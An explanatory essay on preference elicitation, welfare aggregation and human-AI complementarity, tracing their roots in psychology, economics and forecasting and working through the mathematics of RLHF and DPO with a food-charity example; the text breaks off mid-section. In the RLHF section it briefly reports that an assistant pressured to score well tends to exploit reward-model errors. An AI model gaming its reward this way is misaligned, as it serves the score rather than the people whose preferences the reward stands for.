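# Preference elicitation, social welfare aggregation and human-AI complementarity in human-centred AI

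## What each idea does and how they fit together

In human-centred AI, designers judge a system by what it does for the people who use it or live with its results. The approach borrows three ideas from older disciplines. Preference elicitation means finding out what people want, by asking them, offering them choices or watching what they do. Social welfare aggregation means deciding what to do when people want different things. Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

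### What "human-centred" means

Ben Shneiderman and Wei Xu are two of the main authors on human-centred AI. Shneiderman, a computer scientist who helped develop the field of human-computer interaction, traces his version to public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would use information about the user's interests to act without being asked, while Shneiderman wanted software that people could understand and control. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he says the aim is to amplify human agency, and he expects future products to be "supertools" and "active appliances" more often than teammates. For an older person who struggles to clear the table, for example, he prefers a small dishwasher built into the table to a robot that carries the plates away.

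These ideas are compatible with extensive automation. Xu (2026) explains in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a designer can aim for high levels of both. For example, a digital camera uses a lot of AI, but the photographer still takes the picture she wants.

Xu's definition is close to Shneiderman's in saying that AI should augment and empower people, not harm or replace them. The two differ over whether AI can be a teammate. Xu accepts an AI system as a possible collaborator as well as a tool, provided that people keep the lead and the final authority. The difference matters a little here because research on complementarity often refers to "human-AI teams", though the word "team" often implies less than it suggests. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity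 in Human-AI Interactions*, use it for the person who makes a prediction with an AI's help, and Shneiderman would have little reason to object.

Other authors use the term more loosely than these two. Xu calls it "not a fixed paradigm" and reports a 2023 review in which Capel and Brereton sorted more than 250 studies into explainable AI, human-centred design and evaluation, human-AI teaming, and ethical AI. None of those categories is specifically about combining conflicting preferences. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, call human-centred AI an umbrella term and list several competing definitions. They do find that developers consistently evaluate their systems by collecting feedback from individual users. They object that this leaves out groups, institutions and people who are affected by a system but never use it.

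### One decision, three questions

Suppose a charity collects surplus food from shops and a dispatcher decides where each load goes, with a software assistant that recommends a recipient. At noon a shop offers forty crates of yoghurt that will expire in two days. A food pantry ten minutes away would take them. So would a shelter forty minutes across the city, in a district that has received much less this month. (The case is invented, though researchers have built an allocation algorithm with a real food charity.)

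Elicitation is the problem of finding out what each stakeholder wants. The shop manager wants the crates gone by closing time, and the volunteer driver wants a short trip. The pantry and the shelter each want the yoghurt, and the charity wants to be fair over the whole month. Only the dispatcher uses the software, so the usual method of collecting user feedback would record her opinion and nobody else's.

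When people disagree about what the assistant should recommend, it needs a rule for combining their preferences, which economists call a social welfare function. Better elicitation does not provide this rule, because even with a perfect record of what everybody wants, somebody has to decide how much a driver's half-hour matters compared with a shelter's empty shelves.

The dispatcher and the assistant may choose better together than either would alone if she can combine its information with her own. The assistant has years of delivery records and can estimate how much yoghurt each site will hand out before it spoils. The dispatcher knows from a phone call this morning that the shelter's fridge has broken. The advantage of working together is lost if she approves whatever the assistant suggests without considering the fridge, or if she ignores its estimates.

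### Preferences and utilities

LMU Munich's *Interdisciplinary Workshop on Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* notes that economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all work with "preferences". In the plain sense, a preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. The driver prefers the pantry to the shelter, for example, but that ranking doesn't measure how strongly he cares.

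A utility is a number that represents how good an option is for a person. With ordinal utility, only the order of the numbers matters, so a driver who gives the pantry 2 and the shelter 1 expresses the same preference as one who gives them 200 and 1. With cardinal utility, the size of the differences also matters.

The distinction can change who gets the yoghurt. Suppose the driver and the shop manager each rate the pantry 6 and the shelter 5, while a resident of the shelter rates the shelter 10 and the pantry 0. The pantry wins by two to one if we count rankings, but the shelter wins by 20 to 12 if we add up utilities. Adding utilities uses more information, but unlike counting rankings, it assumes that a point on the driver's scale is worth the same as a point on the resident's. Rankings alone can't establish that, so the kind of data a charity collects at the start limits which rules it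 can apply later.

Definitions differ on what a social welfare function takes as input. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, defines it as taking each person's ranking. Other definitions use utilities, as the sum above does.

### How preferences get into an AI system

The makers of chat assistants mostly use people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that has already learned to produce text, then follow three steps, which *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) sets out in general form.

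1. People judge the model's outputs, typically by looking at two answers to the same request and marking the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgements, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people chose.
3. Developers train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model stands in for people during training because nobody can ask a person about every answer, and the quality of the result depends on how well it does this. Developers can also keep collecting feedback after release. Wang and colleagues describe how ChatGPT's web page let users give an answer a thumbs up or down and mark a regenerated answer as better, worse or the same.

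For the food charity, the developer might show people pairs of recommendations ("send it to the pantry", "send it to the shelter") and train the assistant on their choices. The result would depend on who was asked, since drivers and shelter residents would produce different reward models. In *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, Conitzer (2024) points out that RLHF in general requires somebody to decide which humans give the feedback and how to weigh them when they conflict. He adds that the same question comes up for Constitutional AI, where the only human input is a list of high-level principles, because somebody has to write the list. He turns to social choice theory for an answer, the mathematical study of turning many people's preferences into one decision.

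Chen and colleagues have a different objection, which is that RLHF treats the person mainly as a source of labels, each concerning an isolated output. An answer that people like in the moment can make the work go worse later, for example by teaching them to rely too much on the system. A request for clarification may be more useful even if people like it less.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

RLHF is a technique for value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with what people want or value. Some researchers instead use "alignment" to mean how often the AI's answer matches the user's own judgement. For example, *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) calls an AI "aligned" if it sides with the human's judgement and so earns trust, and contrasts it with a complementary AI that specialises in correcting the human's errors. A better name for this second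 sense is agreement with the user.

The two can conflict, for example when the dispatcher is sure the shelter will get through all forty crates but the delivery records suggest that half will spoil. Recommending the shelter would agree with her belief. But she wants the food to be eaten, and an assistant that serves that aim has to tell her she is probably wrong.

Chen and colleagues argue for "complementary alignment", in which working well with the person is part of what it means for the AI to be aligned. Another paper sets alignment against complementarity, but the two papers mostly don't disagree about facts, because "alignment" has a different meaning in each.

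### Tasks with a right answer and tasks without one

Some questions have a ground truth, a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Examples are whether a scan shows a tumour and whether the shelter will hand out forty crates by Thursday, even though nobody will know the second answer until then. Whether a neglected district should come before a nearby pantry is a different sort of question, because people who agree on every fact about the yoghurt can still disagree about it.

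Researchers usually measure complementarity on tasks of the first sort. Under the standard definition, as described by Ferrario and colleagues, researchers take cases with known answers, count the errors made by the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and check whether the pair did better than either alone. This only works after the fact, since nobody knows the answers when the decision is made. It also measures only accuracy. A team can pass the test overall while its mistakes fall much more heavily on one group of people than on another, which a food charity would presumably care about.

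When people disagree because they want different things, there is no correct answer to measure errors against, so the charity needs a welfare rule instead. Better forecasts still help everyone understand the options, but the charity can't choose between them on forecasts alone.

Real decisions tend to involve judgements of both truth and taste, and so does the data. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI tried to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts by training reward models on users' feedback about false answers, combined with other comparison data. A single reward score can therefore mix the two kinds of judgement, and you can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

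### From preferences to a test of the team

The three ideas can work in sequence. Elicitation supplies data on what people want, a welfare rule turns the data into an objective, and a test for complementarity checks whether the division of work between person and AI serves that objective. The last step needs a broader test than the one about errors, but Ferrario and colleagues note that the definition of complementarity generalises to utilities or payoffs.

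Once it does, the verdict depends on the objective. Here are invented figures for one month of the charity's deliveries, scored in two ways.

| Objective | Dispatcher alone | Assistant alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meals eaten before they spoil, whole city | 8,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Meals eaten before they spoil, worst-served district | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

On the first objective the pair beats both of its members, so there is complementarity. On the second the dispatcher would have done better without the assistant. The deliveries are the same in both rows. Anyone who announces that a human-AI team shows complementarity has therefore already picked an objective, and in a task like reading scans this is easy to overlook because nearly everyone accepts the objective. (Even there, somebody had to decide how bad a missed tumour is compared with a false alarm.)

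A mistake at one step also affects the later ones. If nobody asked the shelter's residents what they prefer, the aggregation rule can't weigh their preferences, and the human-AI team can pass its complementarity test with an objective that leaves them out.

### Who puts the three together

Several research bodies group these ideas together. The largest example here is the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making, led from Carnegie Mellon University. Aupperlee reports in *Harvard Researchers Part of NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making* that the US National Science Foundation committed $20 million over five years when it announced the institute. One of the institute's founding research programmes combined human-AI complementarity with models of group decisions and the study of how values such as equity shape people's choices. The planned uses included sharing out food, vaccines and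 shelter fairly in a disaster, a problem similar to the dispatcher's.

The institute's annual workshops also combine these subjects. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human-AI Complementarity Workshop* in September 2025 had sessions on AI alignment and human-AI teaming, as well as a working group on group decisions. The theme of the September 2026 workshop was "dynamic alignment" as a route to complementarity, and one keynote speaker, Smitha Milli of Meta, works on AI systems for people with conflicting viewpoints.

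The most concise statement of all three ideas together comes from a smaller event, a July 2025 workshop at Stanford on human-AI collaboration. Its *Call for Contributions* listed two adjacent topics: how to design AI for complementarity, and how to elicit and aggregate users' preferences and values and build AI aligned with them.

A list of topics is a way of organising research, though, not an established joint theory. The groupings are also less complete than they appear. The aggregation programme now described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI-SDM Research* is about producing forecasts from teams of people and AI, so it combines beliefs about what will happen rather than what people want. HCOMP, a conference that grew out of research on crowdsourcing, is now called the Conference on Human-AI Complementarity and Alignment. ACM HCOMP's *Call for Participation* for 2026 includes preference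 learning and human feedback among its topics, but not welfare aggregation.

Even the individual ideas are short of theory. Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity still lacks a clear theoretical basis, and they describe a 2026 framework that came out of the Carnegie Mellon workshops as high-level and programmatic. Before the 2025 workshop, which brought together 70 participants from 43 institutions, the organisers asked what was holding the field back. Chen and colleagues report that the most common answer was a lack of theory about human-AI interaction.

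## The disciplines the ideas come from

Human-AI researchers borrowed most of what theory they have from people working on quite different problems, such as grading handwriting, tasting food and controlling air traffic. Those people set conditions on the use of their methods, but later users have often dropped those conditions.

### Elicitation: from lifted weights to reward models

Someone asked several hundred times which of two similar weights is heavier won't always give the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, used this inconsistency to measure how different two objects seem to a person. He supposed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time, and that the person picks the object whose impression is stronger at that moment. Objects A and B are close together on her scale if she picks A 55 times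 in a hundred, and far apart if she picks it 99 times.

The method doesn't need a physical quantity like weight, so Thurstone also applied it to the excellence of handwriting and to opinions on disputed public issues. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later called the unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method has its own consistency checks. For example, the distances from A to B and from B to C should add up to the distance from A to C.

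His law was for one observer who judges every pair many times. He extended it to a group in which each person judges each pair once, but only on the assumption that the group isn't "split in some curious way with prejudices". The full law gave every object its own degree of ambiguity. The simplest of his five versions, which he recommended for "rather coarse scaling", treats all objects as equally ambiguous.

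Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published their model in 1952, began studying comparisons through work on food tasting. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) explains that tasters tire quickly and use scoring scales in different ways. He quotes two food researchers who found that a numerical scale often turns into a "rubber yardstick". It is easier to ask tasters which of two samples is better. The Bradley-Terry model gives each sample a single rating, and Bradley showed that the model can be derived from a simple version of Thurstone's by replacing the normal curve with another of nearly the same shape.

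Bradley mostly wanted to know whether samples differed at all, for instance whether packaging or an insecticide had changed the taste. For that purpose, he said, you can combine judges who rank the samples differently. To find out what consumers prefer, he wanted a large panel that represented the market. AI developers use his model for something closer to measuring preferences, often without a representative panel.

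In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same kind of formula from the axiom that a person's odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available.

Economists in the 1930s were moving away from psychological scales. In a 1938 article Samuelson complained that his colleagues had given up utility as a psychological explanation, yet their theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted to start from purchases instead. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he aimed to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. Suppose a shopper could have afforded basket B last month but bought basket A. This month prices change and she buys B. If her preferences are consistent, she must no longer be able to afford A, so the economist can tell that she is worse off without asking how she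 feels.

This is revealed preference, although *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) describes it as a programme containing several sharply different theories. Samuelson was careful about what the mathematics meant, noting in his 1970 Nobel lecture that physicists can usefully describe a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimising something, without anyone concluding that the ball is making a choice.

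Decision analysts asked people about their preferences at length. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, was for people facing hard decisions, such as where to put an airport for Mexico City. An analyst interviews the decision-maker, works out how she values each objective and how much of one she would give up for another, and combines the answers into one utility function. The decision-maker can then see what the function implies and change her mind. AI developers still use utility functions but mostly skip the interview, so the person who supplies the preferences rarely sees the model built from them.

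Daniel McFadden, another economist, wanted to predict how people would travel. He recalls in Access Magazine that planners in 1970 treated trips between city zones like gravity between two bodies, which was little use for predicting the effect of a new railway. Drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak, he modelled each traveller's choice from details like waiting times and the walk to the bus stop. He tested the model on BART, the San Francisco rail system, before it opened. The official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

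He adds that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. A model can therefore predict a total very well while misdescribing what people care about, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model to serve those people.

McFadden also attributed the randomness largely to differences between people, whereas in Thurstone's basic case it came from one person's wavering. Travellers with different tastes make different choices from the same options. The two formulas look much alike, so you can't tell from the formula alone whether a 60-40 split comes from one undecided person or from two groups who are each quite sure.

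Computer scientists came to these ideas through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer normally writes the reward, but in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out to infer it from optimal behaviour. They saw two uses for this, teaching machines skills by apprenticeship and discovering what a natural system is optimising. They first described all the reward functions that fit a given behaviour. There are always many, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. They also covered the case where researchers see only samples of the behaviour, which, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is more common in practice, especially with data from human experts.

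Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead of demonstrations in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and said which she preferred, that they were equally good, or that she couldn't compare them. The researchers fitted a reward to the answers using the Bradley-Terry model, which they likened to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. They left out pairs she said she couldn't compare, which was convenient but discarded any sign that she had no common scale for the two clips.

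By this point a statistical formula from psychology was estimating something like the economist's utility function, and a machine was maximising the result. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people's values can't always be put on one scale, and that a preference doesn't record the reasons behind it. Samuelson might have objected more simply, since he used "as if" maximising to describe behaviour, whereas AI developers treat the inferred function as a goal to pursue on the person's behalf. Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behavioral Science*, stay closer to his usage. They propose applying revealed preference to AI systems themselves, inferring the objective a system acts as if it has in order to predict its behaviour, whether or not it really has one.

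### Aggregation: from elections to welfare functions

Jean-Charles de Borda presented his voting method to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. He worried that when voters name only their favourite, the winner can be someone most of them dislike, so he had them rank all the candidates. The Marquis de Condorcet, whose *Essai* appeared in 1785, also studied elections, but he wanted to know how likely a jury or an assembly is to reach the *correct* decision, and he treated votes partly as evidence about a ground truth. AI researchers now call both kinds of problem aggregation, but a rule that is good at finding the truth isn't necessarily good at settling a conflict of interests.

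Utilitarians judged laws and institutions by total happiness. Jeremy Bentham, writing in the 1780s, defined utility as "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Utility*). According to the same entry, the word's meaning has shifted continually. Bentham treated utility as a property of the object, whereas in modern economics it depends on who is judging the object. Adding up happiness also requires comparing one person's happiness with another's, and by the 1930s many economists doubted that this could be done scientifically.

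In 1938, Abram Bergson offered economists a way to continue analysing welfare, which Paul Samuelson developed in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). They wrote social welfare as a function and left its ethical content open, so anyone could put in their own value judgements and the economist would work out what followed. This made the judgements explicit but didn't help anyone choose them.

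Kenneth Arrow asked whether any acceptable rule could derive a society's ranking from its members' rankings. The question grew out of a summer at the RAND Corporation, where analysts were applying game theory to the Soviet Union and the United States, and somebody asked what it meant for a whole country to have a utility function. His *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) is famous for its negative answer. In papers of 1953 and 1955, John Harsanyi brought back strength of preference, which he derived from people's choices under risk, and used it to defend a form of utilitarianism.

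Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) examined how much the conclusions depend on the information given to the rule, and what is lost if that information consists only of rankings. Sen also worried about individual liberty. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* uses his example of two people and a controversial book, in which each cares about what the other reads. If each person decides what they themselves read, the outcome can be one that both like less than another. The chapter calls preferences about other people's choices "nosy" and says they are everywhere in content moderation.

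Many computer scientists began studying voting in the 2000s, and the first international workshop on computational social choice was held in Amsterdam in 2006. They wanted to know how hard it is to compute a winner or to manipulate an election, partly because software agents might need to vote too. Also in 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, which quantifies Sen's concern by measuring how much welfare a voting rule can lose in the worst case because it uses only limited data, such as rankings.

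Most social choice theory starts with a fixed list of voters who have each ranked every option. An AI developer usually has scattered comparisons from whichever annotators took the job, and fits one reward model to all of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that applied alignment methods typically combine people's preferences in ways that overlook how contested values are. Before fitting the model, Bergson would have asked the developer to write down the value judgement behind it, and Thurstone would have asked whether the group was split.

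### Complementarity: from task lists to joint forecasts

Researchers on human-machine teams started by dividing the work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council, which included a list of what each does better. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at working fast, applying force, repeating tasks, storing information briefly, computing and doing many things at once. A designer could then give each task to whichever was better at it.

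Part of the list is now out of date, especially on pattern recognition, but people still write such lists. The IWB Blog describes one by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT, which credits people with qualities including empathy, presence, judgement, creativity and hope.

Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained clinicians with simple statistical rules on predictions such as who would do well in training or break parole. In all but one, the rules did about as well as the clinicians or better. Meehl still saw a role for clinicians, because they may know something the formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The shelter's broken fridge in the food-charity example is the same kind of exception. Meehl and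 others later stressed that people far too often think they have found such an exception.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much early computing research, tracked his own working day for *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding data, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted people to set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. He also expected this partnership to be a stage, perhaps a long one, before machines did most of the thinking alone, which people who cite him as a founder of human-AI teaming tend to leave out.

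Nehemiah Jordan attacked the idea of the list in 1963. He argued that if engineers can describe a human skill precisely enough to compare it with a machine's, they can usually build a machine that does it better, so people would lose every valid comparison. He proposed that designers stop comparing the two and treat them as complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. Of these texts, his is probably the closest to the modern use of "complementary", although he didn't define a test for it.

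The test came more or less from forecasting. In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger used airline passenger numbers to show that a weighted average of two forecasts can have smaller errors than either one. Suppose two unbiased forecasts of a shelter's demand each typically miss by 20 crates, and their errors are unrelated. Their average will typically miss by about 14, because the errors partly cancel. Neither forecaster needs a special talent, and even the worse forecast can help if its errors are different enough from the other's.

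This idea also changed when it was applied to AI. Bates and Granger used a formula to weight each forecast by its past errors. In most human-AI teams, the person combines her own judgement with the AI's in her head, usually without knowing the past errors of either.

### What economists mean by complements

Economists define complementarity more strictly. Two inputs are complements if having more of one raises the marginal product of the other (the output added by one extra unit), and substitutes if having more of one lowers it.

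Suppose a person alone produces 10, an AI alone produces 8, and the two together produce 15. Human-AI researchers call this complementarity because the team produces more than either member alone. To an economist, the two are substitutes, because the AI lowers the person's marginal product, the amount she adds to output, from 10 to 15 − 8 = 7.

Suppose output is zero when neither the person nor the AI is working. The human-AI researcher's test then requires the team to produce more than 10, the better of the two individual outputs, while the economist's requires more than 18, their sum. An output between 10 and 18 passes only the first test. If this team produced 20, the person would add 12 to the AI's 8, and the two would be complements in both senses.

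On many tasks that researchers use, the economist's test is impossible to pass. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a coin toss might get 50%, a person 80% and an AI 85%. The person improves on the coin by 30 points. For her and the AI to be complements, she would have to add more than 30 points to the AI's 85%, for a total above 115%. So a study that finds complementarity in diagnosis, say, is very weak evidence that AI makes doctors more valuable to a hospital.

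An employer cares about the 7 that the person adds to the AI's output. Suppose she earns 9 and the AI costs nothing. Before the AI arrived, she was worth hiring because she produced 10. Now the employer keeps 15 − 9 = 6 with the team and 8 with the AI alone. She loses her job even though the team does better work, unless she accepts less than 7 or the employer finds her something else to do.

### Augmenting or replacing workers

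The economist Erik Brynjolfsson uses the word in this economic sense in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argues that AI developers focus too much on imitating people, the goal that Alan Turing's test suggested. A machine that imitates a worker can substitute for her, and she then loses bargaining power in the labour market and in politics. The "trap" is that people without power can't easily change the arrangement. If AI lets people do things they couldn't before, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains. He thinks developers, managers and tax rules currently favour replacement too much.

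Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors reach a similar policy view through a different argument. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) divide work into tasks. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which hurts workers unless productivity rises enough to increase demand for them elsewhere, or new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. The worst case is what they call "so-so" technology, such as an automated phone line that replaces staff but is hardly any better. In a 2023 policy memo, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued that "pro-worker" AI is possible but that the industry won't produce enough of it on its own. They proposed taxing labour and equipment more equally and giving workers a say in how firms adopt AI, among other measures.

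Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied to this line of argument in 2023, in *Do We Want Less Automation?* and a companion paper, pointing out that a technology that automates one person's work can augment another's. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which hurt them but let many more people drive for a living. I think this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to label a technology "augmenting" at the design stage, because the label depends on which worker you consider. The argument is a weaker answer to Brynjolfsson's worry about power, since the new drivers are easier to replace than the old ones.

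Brynjolfsson also co-wrote Jackson and colleagues' 2025 paper, which is more cautious than his essay. They expect AI both to augment people and to displace them, possibly on an unusually wide scale. They say that finding out whether AI raises or lowers people's productivity in particular tasks is only a first step, because wages and employment also depend on where displaced workers go and where demand for workers grows.

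A newer argument shifts the focus from the worker to the conditions around her. An August 2026 post on the IWB Blog summarises a paper in which Loaiza and Rigobon say that AI will need "system-level complements" before it improves general welfare, such as institutions, skills, infrastructure and better measurements, including ones that separate augmentation from automation. Cars, similarly, needed roads, traffic laws, driver education and insurance. These are complements in the economist's sense, since a road makes a car more valuable. But they complement the technology, and whether they also help a particular worker depends on what is built. This is why Loaiza and Rigobon's list includes retraining and labour standards that spread the gains.

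## How choices are turned into estimated preferences

RLHF turns people's choices between answers into scores and trains an assistant on those scores. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but it relies on assumptions about the people who made the choices.

### Ways of asking

A developer who wants to know the preferences of the food charity's dispatcher could ask in several ways.

| Format | Example | What it reveals | What it costs her |
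| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise choice | "Pantry or shelter?" | Which of two is better, but not by how much | Little per question, but there are many questions |
| Ranking | "Put these five sites in order" | The order of every pair on the list | More thought as the list grows |
| Rating | "Score this plan from 1 to 7" | Strength of preference, if people use the scale alike | Little time, but it's hard to stay consistent |
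| Correction | She changes the recommended site | What she would rather have had | Enough skill to do the task herself |
| Free text | "Why did you send it there?" | Reasons and exceptions | Time to think and write |
| Observed behaviour | A log of her past deliveries | What she did in the circumstances | Nothing extra |

AI developers mostly use pairwise choices. Even when annotators rank several answers at once, developers often break the ranking into pairs (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). A ranking of five answers gives ten pairs, but these aren't ten independent judgements.

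*Conclusion*, the last chapter of Stanford's preference-learning textbook, describes pairwise comparisons as reliable but expensive. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), researchers paid people $4 to answer twelve questions, ten of which asked them to choose between two arguments. People took 13.5 minutes on average, a little over a minute per question. Comparing conversations takes more work. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), participants sent each message to two anonymous models side by side, and the median conversation lasted six turns.

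Observed behaviour is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Stanford's *Whose?*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of two academic reviewers, one of whom writes 800 words per review and the other 400. The second may know just as much but have less time, so a developer who treats length as a sign of expertise could misjudge her.

### From choices to scores

Developers get from choices to scores with a random utility model, which generalises Thurstone's idea. Each option has a fixed score r, and a person picks the option whose score plus random noise is higher at that moment. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's own model. Noise from a slightly lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

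P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 0 between the scores gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because only the gaps matter. The gap measures how reliably people choose A, which isn't quite the same as how much they care. For example, if everyone slightly prefers A and always chooses it, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

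The formula also works backwards, because the gap is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 62%. The first gap is log(0.73/0.27), about 1.0, and the second is log(0.62/0.38), about 0.49. A is therefore about 1.48 above C, and the model predicts that A will beat C in about 82% of comparisons, although nobody has compared them. (Thurstone's normal curve also gives 82%.)

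Estimating scores without comparing every pair saves a lot of work. *STATe-of-Thoughts* scored 5,000 arguments from 50,000 comparisons by an AI judge, whereas comparing every pair would have taken about 12.5 million.

Suppose people then compare A with C, and A wins only 60% of the time. No three scores can produce win rates of 73%, 62% and 60%. If each figure comes from twenty comparisons, the mismatch could easily be due to chance. With a hundred comparisons of each pair, the mismatch is nearly three standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

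The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* give three reasons why real choices don't fit a single consistent preference: noise, "irrationality" and differences between people. The model already includes noise, which leaves the other two. Even one person's choices can fail to fit if she has conflicting standards, for example if she judges A against B on accuracy but A against C on tone.

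Differences between people are also enough on their own to produce these percentages. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 rank the answers A, B, C, 25 rank them C, B, A, 13 rank them C, A, B, and 2 rank them B, C, A. Each person is consistent, and together 73% prefer A to B, 62% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C.

A developer can still fit the Bradley-Terry model to this group. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted model predicts about 65%, 54% and 68%, which is wrong for all three pairs. The scores still put the answers in a sensible order, because fitting the model implicitly applies a voting rule. But the developer won't notice the errors without checking the predictions against the data.

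### Fitting the reward model

An assistant can write an unlimited number of different answers, so a developer can't keep a list of scores. The reward model is instead a program, usually itself built from a language model, that takes a request x and an answer y and outputs a number r(x, y). Developers adjust it to minimise the logistic loss, added up over all the comparisons:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))))

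If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. A wrong prediction therefore raises the loss more than a correct one lowers it, which discourages large gaps that the data don't support. When 73% of people choose A over B, the average loss is 0.69 with no gap, 0.58 with a gap of 1 and 0.86 with a gap of 3. It is lowest with a gap of 0.99, which reproduces the 73%.

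Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model must generalise from the answers, requests and annotators in the data to new answers, new requests and a wider population of users.

### Training the assistant on the scores

In the last step of RLHF, developers could train the assistant simply to get the highest possible score. But reward models make mistakes, and an assistant under strong pressure to score well tends to end up exploiting them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

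average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the assistant in training and π₀ is the starting model, each of which gives every possible answer a probability. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers the new assistant gives. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to where it started. (Halpern and colleagues write the weight as 1/β, so their β has the opposite effect.)

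If the assistant could take on any probabilities at all, this problem would have an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's starting probability grows or shrinks according to its score, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The following table shows this for answers A, B and C, which have scores of 1.48, 0.49 and 0, when the starting model usually gives C.

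| Answer | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10.0% | 28.8% | 93.3% |
| B | 30.0% | 32.0% | 5.2% |
| C | 60.0% | 39.2% | 1.5% |

Under the stronger penalty, the assistant still gives C most often, even though C has the lowest score. Under the weaker penalty, it almost always gives A, although the same scores imply that people would choose C over A about 18% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in scores can greatly change the assistant's behaviour, and so can small errors in the reward model.

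Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it directly for a real assistant. RLHF instead approximates the solution by trial and error.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Two answers to the same request have the same Z(x), so it cancels when you subtract one reward from the other. You can check this in the table with β = 1. Training multiplied A's probability by 2.88 and B's by 1.07, and the logarithms of those numbers differ by 0.99, which is the original gap between A and B.

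A developer can therefore put this expression into the logistic loss in place of the reward model's scores and train the assistant directly on people's choices. This needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If the 60% figure shows that a single set of scores doesn't describe the group, DPO has the same problem.

### Choosing the next question

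People have limited patience, so it would help to ask only the most informative questions. For estimating the gap between two options' scores, these are comparisons where either option is about equally likely to be chosen. The statistical information in one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first option is chosen. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when p is 0.95.

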